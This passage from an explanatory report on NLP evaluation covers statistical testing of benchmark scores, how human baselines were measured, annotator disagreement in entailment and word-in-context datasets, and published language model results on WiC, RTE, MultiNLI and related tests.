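Neither formula works for F1, because F1 is not an average of item scores. For F1, Bowyer and colleagues start from the confusion matrix, add 1 to each count and draw 2,000 random matrices that are plausible given those counts. They compute the F1 of each matrix and take the middle 95% of the results.

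### When overlapping intervals hide a real difference

Two systems can differ significantly on WiC even if their 95% confidence intervals overlap, as they do when system A gets 78% and system B gets 76%, each with a margin of about 2.2 points either way. Both systems answered the same items, and a hard item tends to be hard for both. A paired test removes this shared difficulty by using only the items that exactly one system got right.

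| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 1,036 | 56 |
| **A wrong** | 28 | 280 |

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard choice here. The test squares the difference between the two kinds of disagreement and divides by their sum: (56 − 28)² / (56 + 28) = 9.3. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so A's lead is unlikely to be luck. The paired interval for the lead is 2.0 ± 1.3 points. Without pairing, it would be 2.0 ± 3.1 points, which includes zero.

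The result depends on how often the systems disagree. If A alone had been right on 182 items and B alone on 154, both accuracies would be unchanged, but the statistic would be 28² / 336 = 2.3, too small to distinguish the systems. Readers need the item-by-item answers to run this test, so accuracies alone are not enough.

Even a paired test cannot reliably detect small gains when the test set is very small. Card and colleagues estimated the smallest lead over the best systems of May 2020 that a paired test would detect in 80% of attempts. That lead was 1.23 points on RTE and 5.26 points on WNLI, which they count as having 147 items. Papers that claimed a new best score on WNLI reported an average gain of 1.72 points, or two to three items. Real gains of this size mostly go undetected, and those that reach significance tend to look larger than they are, because they reach it only when chance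 inflates the measured gain.

Comparing many models also produces false leads. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair looked different in 19% of the runs. The usual Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs, lowered the figure to about 4%. Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it. Pairing the models' answers by question did not change the count of five.

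### What more items can and cannot fix

Testing on more items narrows the interval around a score, but the score itself may still be what guessing would get. In the June 2026 study of African-language entailment by Tiwari and colleagues, a version of the multilingual model XLM-R Large that had already been fine-tuned on XNLI averaged 33.3% on samples of 50 Swahili items, 34.1% on 100, 32.9% on 300 and 33.1% on 500. The items have three labels, so random guessing would also average about 33%. By the study's criterion, the Swahili score is stable from 300 items, after which the average moves by no more than half a point, but this stability doesn't show that the model does better than guessing.

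The F1 scores show two different ways of getting a third of the items right. I compare two results on 500 items with the guessers' expected scores, taking the three labels as equally common:

| System | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large, Swahili | 33.1 | 0.331 |
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 0.333 |
| AfroXLM-R Large, Zulu | 32.7 | 0.165 |
| Constant answer | 33.3 | 0.167 |

AfroXLM-R Large, a variant with more training on African languages, seems to have given nearly every Zulu item the same label. Tiwari and colleagues describe only the other model as fine-tuned on entailment, and a classifier without that training would behave this way.

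Other scores are too low to be explained by guessing. On 500 Shona items, XLM-R Large got 24.9%, give or take about 3.8 points, which is entirely below the 33.3% expected by chance. A system that scores reliably below chance has some information about the labels but uses it wrongly, like the memorising system on WNLI. One possible cause is a scoring program that numbers the labels in a different order from the model, so that "entailment" counts as "contradiction". Testing on 500 items is enough to rule out bad luck, which 50 would not have been, but even 5,000 would not reveal the cause or correct mistranslated pairs or wrong gold labels.

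The study's measure of uncertainty also shrinks too fast as the sample grows. Tiwari and colleagues report the spread between repeated random samples, which for Swahili fell from 1.9 points at 50 items to 0.4 at 500. Larger samples from the same test set share more items, and samples of the whole set would be identical. The standard-error formula gives 2.1 points at 500 items, which is a better guide to how much the model's score would vary on new Swahili sentences.

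### Putting guessing at zero

Since guessing scores differ between tests, raw scores from two tests are hard to compare. Rescaling puts the baseline at 0 and some ceiling, often the human score, at 1:

rescaled score = (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Fine-tuned BERT got similar scores on WiC (69.5) and RTE (71.6). The guessing baselines are 50.0 and 50.3, and SuperGLUE's estimates of human accuracy are 80.0 and 93.6. BERT therefore covered 19.5 / 30.0 = 0.65 of the gap between the baseline and estimated human accuracy on WiC, but only 21.3 / 43.3 = 0.49 on RTE.

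Scores are misleading if the guessing baseline isn't subtracted. Wang and colleagues plotted GLUE results after dividing each score by the human score, and on that scale always giving the same answer on WiC would score 0.63. Arčon and colleagues subtract the baseline but then divide by it, which gives GPT-4o −0.03 on questions about noun categories and −0.59 on questions about sign languages. The highest possible score on that measure depends on the baseline. A perfect system would get 1.0 with a baseline of 50% but only 0.11 with a baseline of 90%.

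Rescaling also magnifies the uncertainty. BERT's interval on WiC is ±2.4 points, which becomes ±0.08 after dividing by 30. The result depends on the ceiling too. If the ceiling is 100% instead of the human estimates, BERT scores 0.39 on WiC and 0.43 on RTE, so RTE becomes its better task.

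## How well do people do, and how often do they disagree?

The human scores for the three SuperGLUE tests were measured in different ways. For WiC, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados drew four random sets of 100 items from the test set and gave each set to one annotator. The annotators, who were not lexicographers and had no dictionary, scored 79%, 79%, 80% and 82%, and the average of 80% became the human baseline.

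For RTE, *Human vs. Muppet* describes a larger exercise with crowdworkers. Each worker practised on 20 items, could click to see the answers, and moved on to the real task after getting at least 65% right. Five workers then labelled each of 500 random test items, and their majority answer matched the gold label on 93.6% of them. *SuperGLUE* reports a macro-F1 of 95.8 from a similar exercise for CommitmentBank, with 30 practice items and 100 test items.

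| Test | Human score | Test items that people labelled | How the answers became a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | 80.0 (accuracy) | Four sets of 100, from 1,400 | Average of four people's scores |
| RTE | 93.6 (accuracy) | 500 of 3,000 | Majority vote of five people |
| CommitmentBank | 95.8 (macro-F1) | 100 of 250 | Majority vote of five people |

A majority vote can hide many individual mistakes. Suppose five people are each right on 80% of items and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is then right on 94%:

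0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.942

The 14-point gap between the WiC and RTE baselines could therefore arise even if one person found the two tests equally hard. Real people share some of their mistakes, so pooling helps them less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. Two WiC annotators had 50 items in common and agreed on 80% of them. If their mistakes were unrelated and each was right 80% of the time, they would be expected to agree on only 68%. If both scored 80% on the shared items, they were both right on 35 and both wrong on 5. With 50 items, the difference between 80% and 68% could be due to chance, but some gold labels may also go against what most readers think.

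The human baseline on WiC also depends on which pairs the creators kept. Two annotators scored 56% and 58% on 100 of the pairs removed because their senses were too close. If all the removed pairs were labelled False, as the pruning rule implies, each annotator saw one meaning in more than 40% of the pairs where WordNet lists two. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados expected that people would have scored substantially higher if they had seen the sense definitions.

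### The case against the human baselines

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, argue that such comparisons between people and systems are unfair to people. One complaint is that people answered only a sample of the items, while systems label the whole test set. This matters less than it may seem because the samples were random, which makes the human score less precise but does not push it up or down. The margin of error is about 4 points either way for WiC and 2 for RTE, so a system that scores 78% on WiC could be slightly worse or slightly better than people.

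Their objection to mixing averages with majority votes is more serious, because mixing them changes the human score, as the calculation above shows. Workers' pay also varied, from $3.60 an hour on one SuperGLUE task to $23.75 on others, and some teams did not report it.

Systems also get far more practice than the people they are compared with. *Human vs. Muppet* compared BERT with people on another GLUE task, which asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. After training on 364,000 pairs, BERT's F1 was 12.6 points higher than that of people who had seen 20 pairs. When BERT was trained on only 500 pairs, its F1 was about 8 points lower than theirs. Much of BERT's lead therefore came from learning that dataset's conventions for which questions count as the same. A human baseline with 20 practice items measures how well people do with little knowledge of such conventions.

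Declerck and colleagues also list gold labels that they consider wrong or ambiguous. In their WiC example, one sentence is about a senator who received severe criticism from an opponent, and the other is about a politician who received public criticism for a controversial stance. The gold label is "different meanings", although one WordNet definition fits both uses of "criticism". In an RTE item, the premise is about women in the parliaments of most Pacific countries, and the hypothesis is about women in parliament in general. The gold label, "entailment", is hard to defend.

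Some of their other complaints are weaker. In one RTE item, a company claims that former employees revealed trade secrets, and the hypothesis is that trade secrets were stolen. They object to the label "not entailment", but an interested party's accusation does not make a theft most probably true. In a CommitmentBank item, a speaker does not think that "they've ever made a movie" of an author's books. Declerck and colleagues want the label "neutral" because the speaker does not know. But CommitmentBank's labels record what the speaker believes, and people who say "I don't think they have" usually mean they believe they haven't. So a careful reader can disagree with both the gold label and its critics.

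### The Copenhagen test

To check whether dictionary examples separate meanings clearly, Declerck and colleagues asked 25 people at a 2022 language technology conference in Copenhagen to label six WiC items. Like the original annotators, they judged without a dictionary.

| Word | The two uses | Gold label | Voted "same" | Voted "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| line | a phone line that was dead / a dedicated line | Same | 11 | 14 |
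| love | a mother's love / the theater as a first love | Different | 9 | 16 |
| work | dough that does not work easily / work the phones | Different | 9 | 16 |
| fall | fall asleep / fall to pieces | Same | 7 | 17 |
| picture | a depressing picture of life / no clear picture of himself | Different | 18 | 7 |
| take | take sugar in coffee / take a reading of tremors | Different | 4 | 21 |

Most votes went against the gold label on "line", "fall" and "picture". Of the 149 votes (one is missing for "fall"), 78 (52%) matched the gold labels, about what random guessing would give.

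Six items can show that WiC contains pairs on which competent readers reject the gold label or divide almost evenly, but not how common such pairs are. Declerck and colleagues chose the items, and three of the six also appear in their own list of problematic ones. The random samples behind the official baseline are better evidence of how common these pairs are, and there people matched the gold label four times out of five. Most participants rejected the gold label on three of the six items, but the evidence is not equally strong for all three. A 14 to 11 split would often occur if opinion were evenly divided, while 18 to 7 on "picture" is harder to attribute to chance. The participants, many of whom probably spoke English as a second language, were also a different group from the original annotators. Declerck and colleagues conclude only that dictionary examples are not always clear, and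 the test supports that conclusion.

### Disagreement about entailment

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement is just noise, such as slips and careless clicks, that averaging over more people would remove. They took 100 pairs from each of five entailment datasets. Fifty crowdworkers rated each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

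If each pair has one right answer and people only miss it by varying amounts, the ratings should form a single bell curve around that answer. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single curve and one that could use several. They then compared how well the models predicted the ten ratings. Most pairs needed only one curve. But for 20% of pairs, a second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings, and models with several curves generally predicted the unseen ratings at least as well as those with one, so the split recurred among new raters.

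The causes they describe are ordinary features of language. People differed on whether swatting something has to be forceful, and on how far "confess that" commits the reader to believing what was confessed. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether more context would reduce disagreement by showing raters single words, then sentences, then whole paragraphs. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain part of the rise, but it would scatter ratings at random and would not by itself produce two camps. The evidence for two camps grew between words and sentences and then levelled off.

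Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, kept the three usual labels and collected 100 answers per item. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 1,514 SNLI and 1,599 MultiNLI development items on which only three of the five original annotators had chosen the gold label. Workers first had to pass a test on clear items, which 40% failed, and the team kept testing those who passed on further clear items.

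Two SNLI items show that the extra answers can make a label clear or reveal an even split. In the first, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators chose "entailment", but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neutral". In the second, a person is gliding with a huge parachute as the sun rises, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. The new annotators split 50 to 50 between "entailment" and "neutral", and another hundred would be unlikely to settle it.

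The new majority label differed from the gold label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MultiNLI items, all of which were chosen for low agreement. The changed labels make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets. These are minimum figures, because Nie and colleagues did not relabel the items with higher agreement.

A second panel of 100 people also labeled 200 items from each part. On the MultiNLI items, the second panel's majority label matched the first panel's 86% of the time but the original gold label only 66% of the time. A system that scored 66% against those gold labels would have done as well as the majority vote of 100 people.

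### Telling an error from a second reading

A split vote can combine real differences of interpretation with plain mistakes. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators labelled 500 MultiNLI items and explained every label, which produced 1,933 explanations. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports that two months later, in a blind second round, the same four people judged whether each label and its explanation made sense together. That came to 7,732 judgments. A label counts as an error if the reason for it is invalid, and as variation if people chose different labels for valid reasons.

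*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) reports that 333 of 498 items from this dataset received more than one label in the first round. Of these, 117 (35%) had at least one label rejected in the second round, and the rest kept all their labels. The share of items with multiple labels and the share of those with a rejected label both depend on the source, since the 500 items came from ChaosNLI's low-agreement pool. The same four people wrote the labels and judged them, so a misunderstanding they all shared would have passed as valid.

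Weber-Genzel and colleagues used the dataset to test how well programs find labelling errors. GPT-4 did best among the programs but was less accurate than people. Finding errors automatically is harder than finding disagreement, because a rare answer may be reasonable.

### Where the variation comes from

Words such as "not", "every" and "most" seem likely to cause disagreement. They can reverse or block the usual inference from a detailed sentence to a vaguer one, as "at most" does in the FraCaS pair about commissioners, and some readers may miss this.

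In July 2026, Choi measured how much of the disagreement such words explain in the 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI items of ChaosNLI. A program with fixed rules tagged each sentence for negation, quantifiers and similar words, and Choi compared the tags with how evenly each item's 100 answers were spread. People disagreed somewhat more when the hypothesis contained words that reverse or block the usual inference, but the tags explained only about 3% to 5% of the variation between items. Given one item from the more disputed half and one from the less disputed half, a classifier using the tags identified the more disputed item 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

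The tags miss some disagreement, for example on an item without any such word. Its premise is that tourist information offices "can be very helpful", and its hypothesis is that some of them are very unhelpful. The answers were 25 for entailment, 49 for neutral and 26 for contradiction. Some readers probably took "can be" as a hint that not all offices are helpful, while others read the premise as praise.

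Choi's result does not prove that sentence structure is unimportant. Choi's program ignores conditionals and comparatives, and a hand check suggested that about one in nine of the hypotheses it flagged contained none of the words on its list. Choi also found that errors at this rate could shrink the difference between the two groups of sentences to almost nothing. ChaosNLI contains only disputed items, which leaves less variation to explain than a full dataset would.

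Missing information may also explain some of the disagreement. SNLI's premises are photo captions, so an annotator who sees the photograph can check details that the caption omits. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (November 2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues took 225 SNLI items originally labeled "neutral" and had the same five people judge each hypothesis twice, first against the caption and later against the picture. Each time, the annotators gave a label, a reason and a confidence rating from 1 to 6.

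The pictures did not clearly reduce disagreement, which fell on 63 items and rose on 85. Average disagreement, on a measure that is 0 when all five agree, went from 0.47 to 0.54, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.01 to 0.15. On another 22 items, the amount of disagreement stayed the same but the mix of labels changed. Counting all three groups, Riedler and colleagues describe disagreement as restructured on 170 of the 225 items.

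That figure overstates the effect of the pictures. With five annotators, an item normally counts if one person changes one answer, and people often change some answers when they repeat a task. A control group that judged the same captions twice without pictures would have shown how much change to expect anyway. The annotators' reasons are more informative. The 170 items gave 850 pairs of answers by the same person, and in 157 of these pairs the reason changed but the label didn't. Confidence also stayed fairly high where people disagreed. It averaged 4.7 on captions with a three-to-two split, compared with 5.4 where all five agreed, so many annotators in the minority were not just guessing.

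### Scoring a model against the spread of answers

If an item has no single right answer, its gold label can be replaced by the shares of people who chose each label. A model also produces shares, in the form of probabilities, and the score is the distance between the two sets. Nie and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance. Let p be the human shares, q the model's probabilities and m the average of the two. Then

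distance = √(½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)), where KL(p, m) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

The sum runs over the labels. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. For the parachute item, where people split 50 to 50 and the gold label is "entailment", three imaginary models would get these results:

| Model's probabilities (entailment / neutral / contradiction) | Marked against the gold label | Distance from people's answers |
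|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 / 0 | Right | 0.09 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 / 0 | Right | 0.38 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 / 0 | Wrong | 0.09 |

Accuracy separates the first model from the third, although they describe human opinion equally well, and treats the first and second as equals.

The label distributions from two panels of 100 people differed by 0.06 on the SNLI items and 0.07 on the MultiNLI items. The best of nine fine-tuned models from 2018–2020 differed from the human distributions by 0.22 and 0.31. On the MultiNLI items, giving each label a probability of one third produced a difference of 0.30, which was better than all nine models. Those models were trained to predict a single label, with no reward for expressing uncertainty.

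Newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which might lead them to consider more than one reading. In January 2026, Chen, Hull and colleagues tested this in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using seven open models and the three parts of ChaosNLI, the third of which asks which of two events better explains a short story. They compared each model's probabilities with people's answers before and after the model reasoned, using a closely related measure of the gap. The gap shrank in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, but on the MultiNLI items, five of the seven models matched the majority label less often after reasoning.

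Chen and colleagues then gave each model the reasoning that another had written. On the MultiNLI items, the reasoning text accounted for 99% of the differences in final accuracy. The model reading it accounted for 83% of the differences in how far the probabilities were from the shares of people choosing each answer. Reasoning largely determines which answer a model ranks first, while the probabilities of the other answers still depend mostly on the model. The 99% is less striking than it sounds, because reasoning often ends by stating its conclusion, which the second model only has to repeat. The method also assumes that one model's probabilities should resemble the spread of people's answers, although a person who is sure of an answer may know that others would disagree.

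### A graded scale for word meaning

For word-in-context, the main alternative to yes or no is a scale of how closely two uses are related. Schlechtweg, Choppa and colleagues (2025), in *CoMeDi Shared Task*, ran a competition on data from seven languages with four grades. Their examples compare the arm of a human body with other uses of "arm":

| Grade | Meaning of the grade | Compared with a person's arm |
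|---|---|---|
| 4 | Identical | Another person's arm |
| 3 | Closely related | The arm of the Statue of Liberty |
| 2 | Distantly related | An arm of the sea |
| 1 | Unrelated | Arms and ammunition |

In one part of the competition, systems had to predict the median of the annotators' grades. The organisers scored them with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. They used a version that penalises confusing a 1 with a 4 more than confusing a 3 with a 4. The best team averaged 0.66 over the languages, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.95, which was based on how well one annotator predicts the others' median.

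That ceiling overstates how well people do on ordinary pairs. Before scoring, the organisers removed every pair on which two annotators differed by more than one grade, and every pair whose median fell between two grades. In the Chinese data, which had exactly two annotators per pair, this removed all disagreement and made the ceiling 1.0. The first part of the competition has a finer scale than WiC but still leaves out the most disputed items.

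In the other part, the organisers kept them and had systems predict the disagreement. They measured it as the average difference between annotators' grades for each pair, so grades of 2, 3 and 2 give (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. Systems ranked the pairs from least to most disputed, and the best team's correlation with the true ranking averaged only 0.23 over the languages. Another team reached the highest correlation for a single language, 0.54 in Chinese. In English, no team got above 0.08.

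The systems may be better at identifying hard pairs than the low correlations suggest. Most languages had between two and three annotators per pair on average, which gives only a very rough estimate of how much a larger group would disagree. The measure also depends on how many people answered. Grades of 1 and 4 give a disagreement of 3, but adding a second grade of 1 lowers it to 2. Schlechtweg and colleagues suspect that this is one reason the results were better for Chinese, where every pair had the same number of annotators.

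### Why one gold label may still be the better choice

Most entailment pairs have one answer that nearly everyone accepts. In Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's data, about 80% of pairs had no sizeable group that disagreed with the main answer, so a single label loses little information about them. A single label is also much cheaper to collect. Nie and colleagues paid up to 50 cents per ten answers, so their 464,500 answers cost at most about $23,000. At the same rate, 100 answers for each of MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs would cost about $2 million.

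The spread of answers is not automatically a better standard, either. It includes the mistakes that Weber-Genzel and colleagues found, and it depends on who took part. Someone who wants to know whether a contract rules out a payment needs the correct reading, even if 40% of crowdworkers would get it wrong. Declerck and colleagues, who favour recording several answers, accept that both approaches have their uses. Annotators can be asked for their own view or told to apply one interpretation. The 2021 word-in-context dataset did the second, using a shared dictionary rule, and its English annotators almost always agreed.

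Distance between distributions is also a flawed score, because a system that spreads its probabilities across the labels can do well without understanding much. Nie and colleagues tested nine models, and DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, had the lowest accuracy on both the SNLI and the MultiNLI items. But on one of their two distance measures, it was the closest to people on both sets, probably because it spread its probabilities more evenly.

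A benchmark can keep its single labels and still take disagreement into account by reporting accuracy separately for clear and disputed items. *Human vs. Muppet* does a simple version of this for RTE. On items where all five workers gave the same answer, people matched the gold label 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.6% on all items. BERT's accuracy rose by only 3 points, to 73.0%, so most of its errors in 2019 were on items that people found easy. This comparison needs only five answers per item, but the benchmark's makers have to publish those answers along with the gold labels.

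## How well do language models do on the two tests?

By 2023 the best fine-tuned systems had passed the human baseline on RTE but were still slightly below it on WiC, where prompted models were much further behind. Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly test open models, often small ones, so there are few published results for the strongest systems of late 2026.

### From BERT to GPT-4o

The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

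| System | How researchers used it | WiC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | – | 50.0 | 50.3 |
| BERT, 2019 | Fine-tuned | 69.5 | 71.6 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Prompted, 32 solved examples | 49.4 | – |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Prompted, no examples | 64.6 | 85.2 |
| Five leading systems, 2023 | Fine-tuned | 77.1–77.7 | 92.6–96.0 |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Prompted, four wordings | 75.5–77.6 | – |
| People | – | 80.0 | 93.6 |

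The BERT figures come from Wang and colleagues, and the GPT-3 figure comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model. The 2023 figures come from *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, in which Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues collected them from the SuperGLUE leaderboard and two studies of ChatGPT. The GPT-4o range comes from Hayashi.

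Systems improved quickly on RTE, from about 56% when GLUE came out in 2018 to 86.3% by July 2019. Wang and colleagues expected the remaining gap with humans to be hard to close, but by 2023 three of the five leading systems scored above the human baseline. Much of the early gain came from training on a larger entailment dataset. RTE has only 2,500 training pairs, and BERT's score rose from 71.6% to 79.0% when Wang and colleagues trained it on MultiNLI first. They used no such extra dataset for WiC.

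On WiC, the best fine-tuned system scored 76.1% in 2020 and 77.7% in 2023, a gain of about 22 items out of 1,400. The top five systems in 2023 were within 8 items of each other, and PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, tied with two of the others. Since such different systems scored nearly the same, the labels probably limit the scores. SuperGLUE's rules barred developers from using the dictionary examples behind WiC's labels, so their systems, like the human annotators, had to guess where the lexicographers had divided a word's meanings.

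Vega v2 had the best RTE score, 96.0%, but its answers on GLUE's diagnostic entailment items had about zero correlation with the gold labels, while the other four systems reached 0.68 to 0.73. Its gender parity score was 100, the maximum. A system that gave nearly every item the same label would get these two diagnostic results, so the developers may have submitted filler answers for the diagnostic sets, which do not count towards the overall leaderboard score.

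GPT-3's failure on WiC stood out because the model did well on other tasks. With 32 solved examples in the prompt and no further training, it beat fine-tuned BERT by 15 points on SuperGLUE's pronoun puzzles and by 19 on a reading task built from news articles. On WiC it scored 20 points below BERT, no better than chance. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* links this to a wider weakness at comparing two pieces of text, including judging whether one sentence implies another.

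When scores are rescaled so that guessing is 0 and the human baseline is 1, ChatGPT gets 0.81 on RTE and 0.49 on WiC. GPT-4o, with a prompt that uses the wording "the same", gets 0.90 on WiC. A prompted model had therefore nearly caught up with the best fine-tuned systems without training on WiC's 5,428 labelled pairs.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The current leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google seem to have no scores on WiC, RTE or ANLI in the research literature. Zubillaga and colleagues list the absence of commercial models such as Claude and GPT as a limitation of their study. Some recent work tests strong models on related tasks instead. For example, *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (2025) tests models on choosing a word's sense from a list, and has the best open and closed models write freely about senses in three other tasks.

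**Word-in-context.** Zubillaga and colleagues scored twelve open models on three WiC datasets by comparing the definitions each model wrote for the two uses of a word. Accuracy ranged from 57.4% to 70.6% in English, 53.9% to 61.1% in Spanish and 50.0% to 57.1% in Basque. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 did best in all three languages, but the 4-billion-parameter version scored only about 5 points lower in English.

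These scores probably understate the models' ability. The team used a similarity cut-off of 0.5 in every language without adjusting it on development data, and a poorly chosen cut-off would pull the scores towards 50%. The Basque results also suggest that the scores are too low. Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque, was 8 points ahead of the original on the team's own dictionary-based test (73.6% against 65.9%, for the 70-billion-parameter versions), but only 1 point ahead on the Basque WiC. In English, however, the indirect method did not lower the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which got 65.8%, compared with between 52.7% and 63.3% when Hayashi asked it directly.

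The choice of dataset can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025), a Llama model fine-tuned only on English WiC pairs scored 85.0% on the English part of the 2021 competition dataset but 67.7% on the English part of XL-WiC. On other XL-WiC languages it sometimes did little better than guessing, with 50.5% in Estonian and 53.2% in Japanese. A Llama model fine-tuned on a mix of languages scored 62.1% in Estonian and 66.9% in Japanese.

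**Entailment.** The recent scores on three-label entailment vary widely, and always answering with one label would get about a third of the items right.

| Test | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | T5, fine-tuned | 92.2 |
| MultiNLI | Gemma 2 9B, prompted | 80.9 |
| MultiNLI | Mistral, prompted | 75.0 |
| MultiNLI | Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | 50.4 |
| SNLI | Model with 0.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 89.7 |
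| ANLI, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | The same model, fine-tuned again | 57.6 / 48.0 / 44.9 |
| AfriXNLI, 16 African languages | Gemma 3 12B, prompted | 41.4 |

The MultiNLI figures come from *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (November 2026), a study of prompts that contain solved examples. The examples raised the F1 of all five models on MultiNLI, by only 1 point for one model but from 0.51 to 0.81 for another. The study compares the best of several set-ups with a single prompt that has no examples, which slightly overstates the benefit of examples, though probably not by 30 points.

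The SNLI and ANLI results are from *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026), in which a program first converts each text into a graph of simple statements. Before fine-tuning, the model was at chance on both datasets. After training on SNLI, it scored 89.2% on SNLI but only 28.5% to 33.0% on ANLI, whose items were written to fool models that did well on datasets like SNLI. Further training on ANLI produced the scores in the table but lowered SNLI accuracy to 78.2%, because the model had learned patterns specific to ANLI partly at the expense of those specific to SNLI. On ANLI's second and third rounds, it scored within a point of the published results for RoBERTa-large, a fine-tuned model from 2019, but on the first round it scored 16 points lower.

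*AfriqueLLM* (2026) tests open models on AfriXNLI with five solved examples in the prompt. Gemma 3 12B got 58.1% right in English and 48.7% in Swahili, but only about a third in Wolof and Lingala. After further training on African-language text, the model's average accuracy over the 16 African languages rose slightly, from 41.4% to 41.8%. The reported overall average went from 43.1% to 43.0% because it includes English and French, where the model lost about 4 points.

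Larger commercial models did much better on new English items. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) uses entailment pairs built on grammatical patterns that carry a meaning of their own, such as "the more, the merrier". With one solved example from the same set, GPT-4o got 90% right, Llama 3 70B 84% and GPT-3.5 69%. When the example came from SNLI instead, the scores fell to 86%, 75% and 58%, so the weaker models depended more on seeing the right kind of example. OpenAI's o1-preview also did well, but it was tested on only part of the data because it was expensive to run.

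### New word pairs, with and without a list of senses

Zhou and colleagues published the most detailed recent study of Word-in-Context (WiC) in September 2026. They suspected that models fail on WiC partly because they aren't told how finely to divide a word's meanings. To test this, they gave models the same sentence pairs with and without a list of the word's possible senses.

The test has two sets of pairs. The coarse set has 2,798 pairs of sentences from an existing disambiguation dataset. It covers 20 nouns, such as "bank", "crane" and "spring", each with two to five very different senses. The fine set has 1,185 pairs of usage examples from WordNet, covering 924 nouns and verbs. In one pair, "room for improvement" and "room to pass" count as different because WordNet defines the first "room" as opportunity and the second as space for movement. In both sets, about half the pairs are "same"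 and half are "different". The pairings in the fine set are new, but models may have memorised the examples, because WordNet has long been public.

The six open models were a large and a small version of each of Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek. The DeepSeek models are versions of Llama that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1. All six date from late 2023 to early 2025, so they are well behind the best current models. The table gives their mean accuracy when they wrote only the label and when they first explained what the word meant. The last row is for the older task of picking a word's sense in a single sentence.

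| Task | List of senses? | Label only | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse pairs | No | 74.9 | 78.5 |
| Coarse pairs | Yes | 81.0 | 84.9 |
| Fine pairs | No | 67.7 | 66.8 |
| Fine pairs | Yes | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| One sentence, coarse senses | Yes | 86.3 | 92.7 |

The list raised mean accuracy by about 6 points on the coarse pairs and by 4 to 5 on the fine ones. This supports, but does not prove, the idea that models lose points because they guess wrongly how the dictionary divides a word's senses. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the list also tells the model what the word can mean. A prompt that gave only the number of senses would have helped separate the two effects.

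Accuracy varied widely between models. With the list and an explanation, the large DeepSeek model got 96.1% of the coarse pairs right and the large Llama 95.3%. The small Mistral got 61.5%, down from 73.0% without the list. Zhou and colleagues write that the list helps "in all settings", which is true of the averages but not of every model.

The coarse averages also weight all 20 nouns equally, although "java" has 824 pairs and "digit" only 10. One more right answer on "digit" raises a model's score by half a point, as much as about 82 more on "java". Small differences between two models on the coarse set therefore mean little.

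### Two chances to go wrong

Even with the same list of senses and an explanation, the models did worse on pairs (84.9%) than on single sentences (92.7%). Zhou and colleagues conclude that comparing two uses adds a difficulty of its own. But a pair contains two words to interpret, and so two chances to make a mistake. Suppose a word has two senses and a model picks the right one in a sentence with probability p. If its mistakes are independent, it gets a pair right when both choices are right or both are wrong:

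p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 0.927, the formula gives 86.5%. The next table compares the formula's prediction for each model with the model's actual accuracy on pairs. The formula is only approximate, since nine of the 20 nouns have more than two senses. For the last column, the model picked a sense for each sentence separately and a program compared the two choices.

| Model | One sentence | Expected on pairs | Actual on pairs | Pairs, one sentence at a time |
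|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 97.0 | 94 | 95.3 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek, 70B | 95.2 | 91 | 96.1 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek, 8B | 93.7 | 88 | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| Mistral, 8x7B | 91.4 | 84 | 84.2 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 90.1 | 82 | 83.5 | 85.6 |
| Mistral, 7B | 89.2 | 81 | 61.5 | 82.3 |

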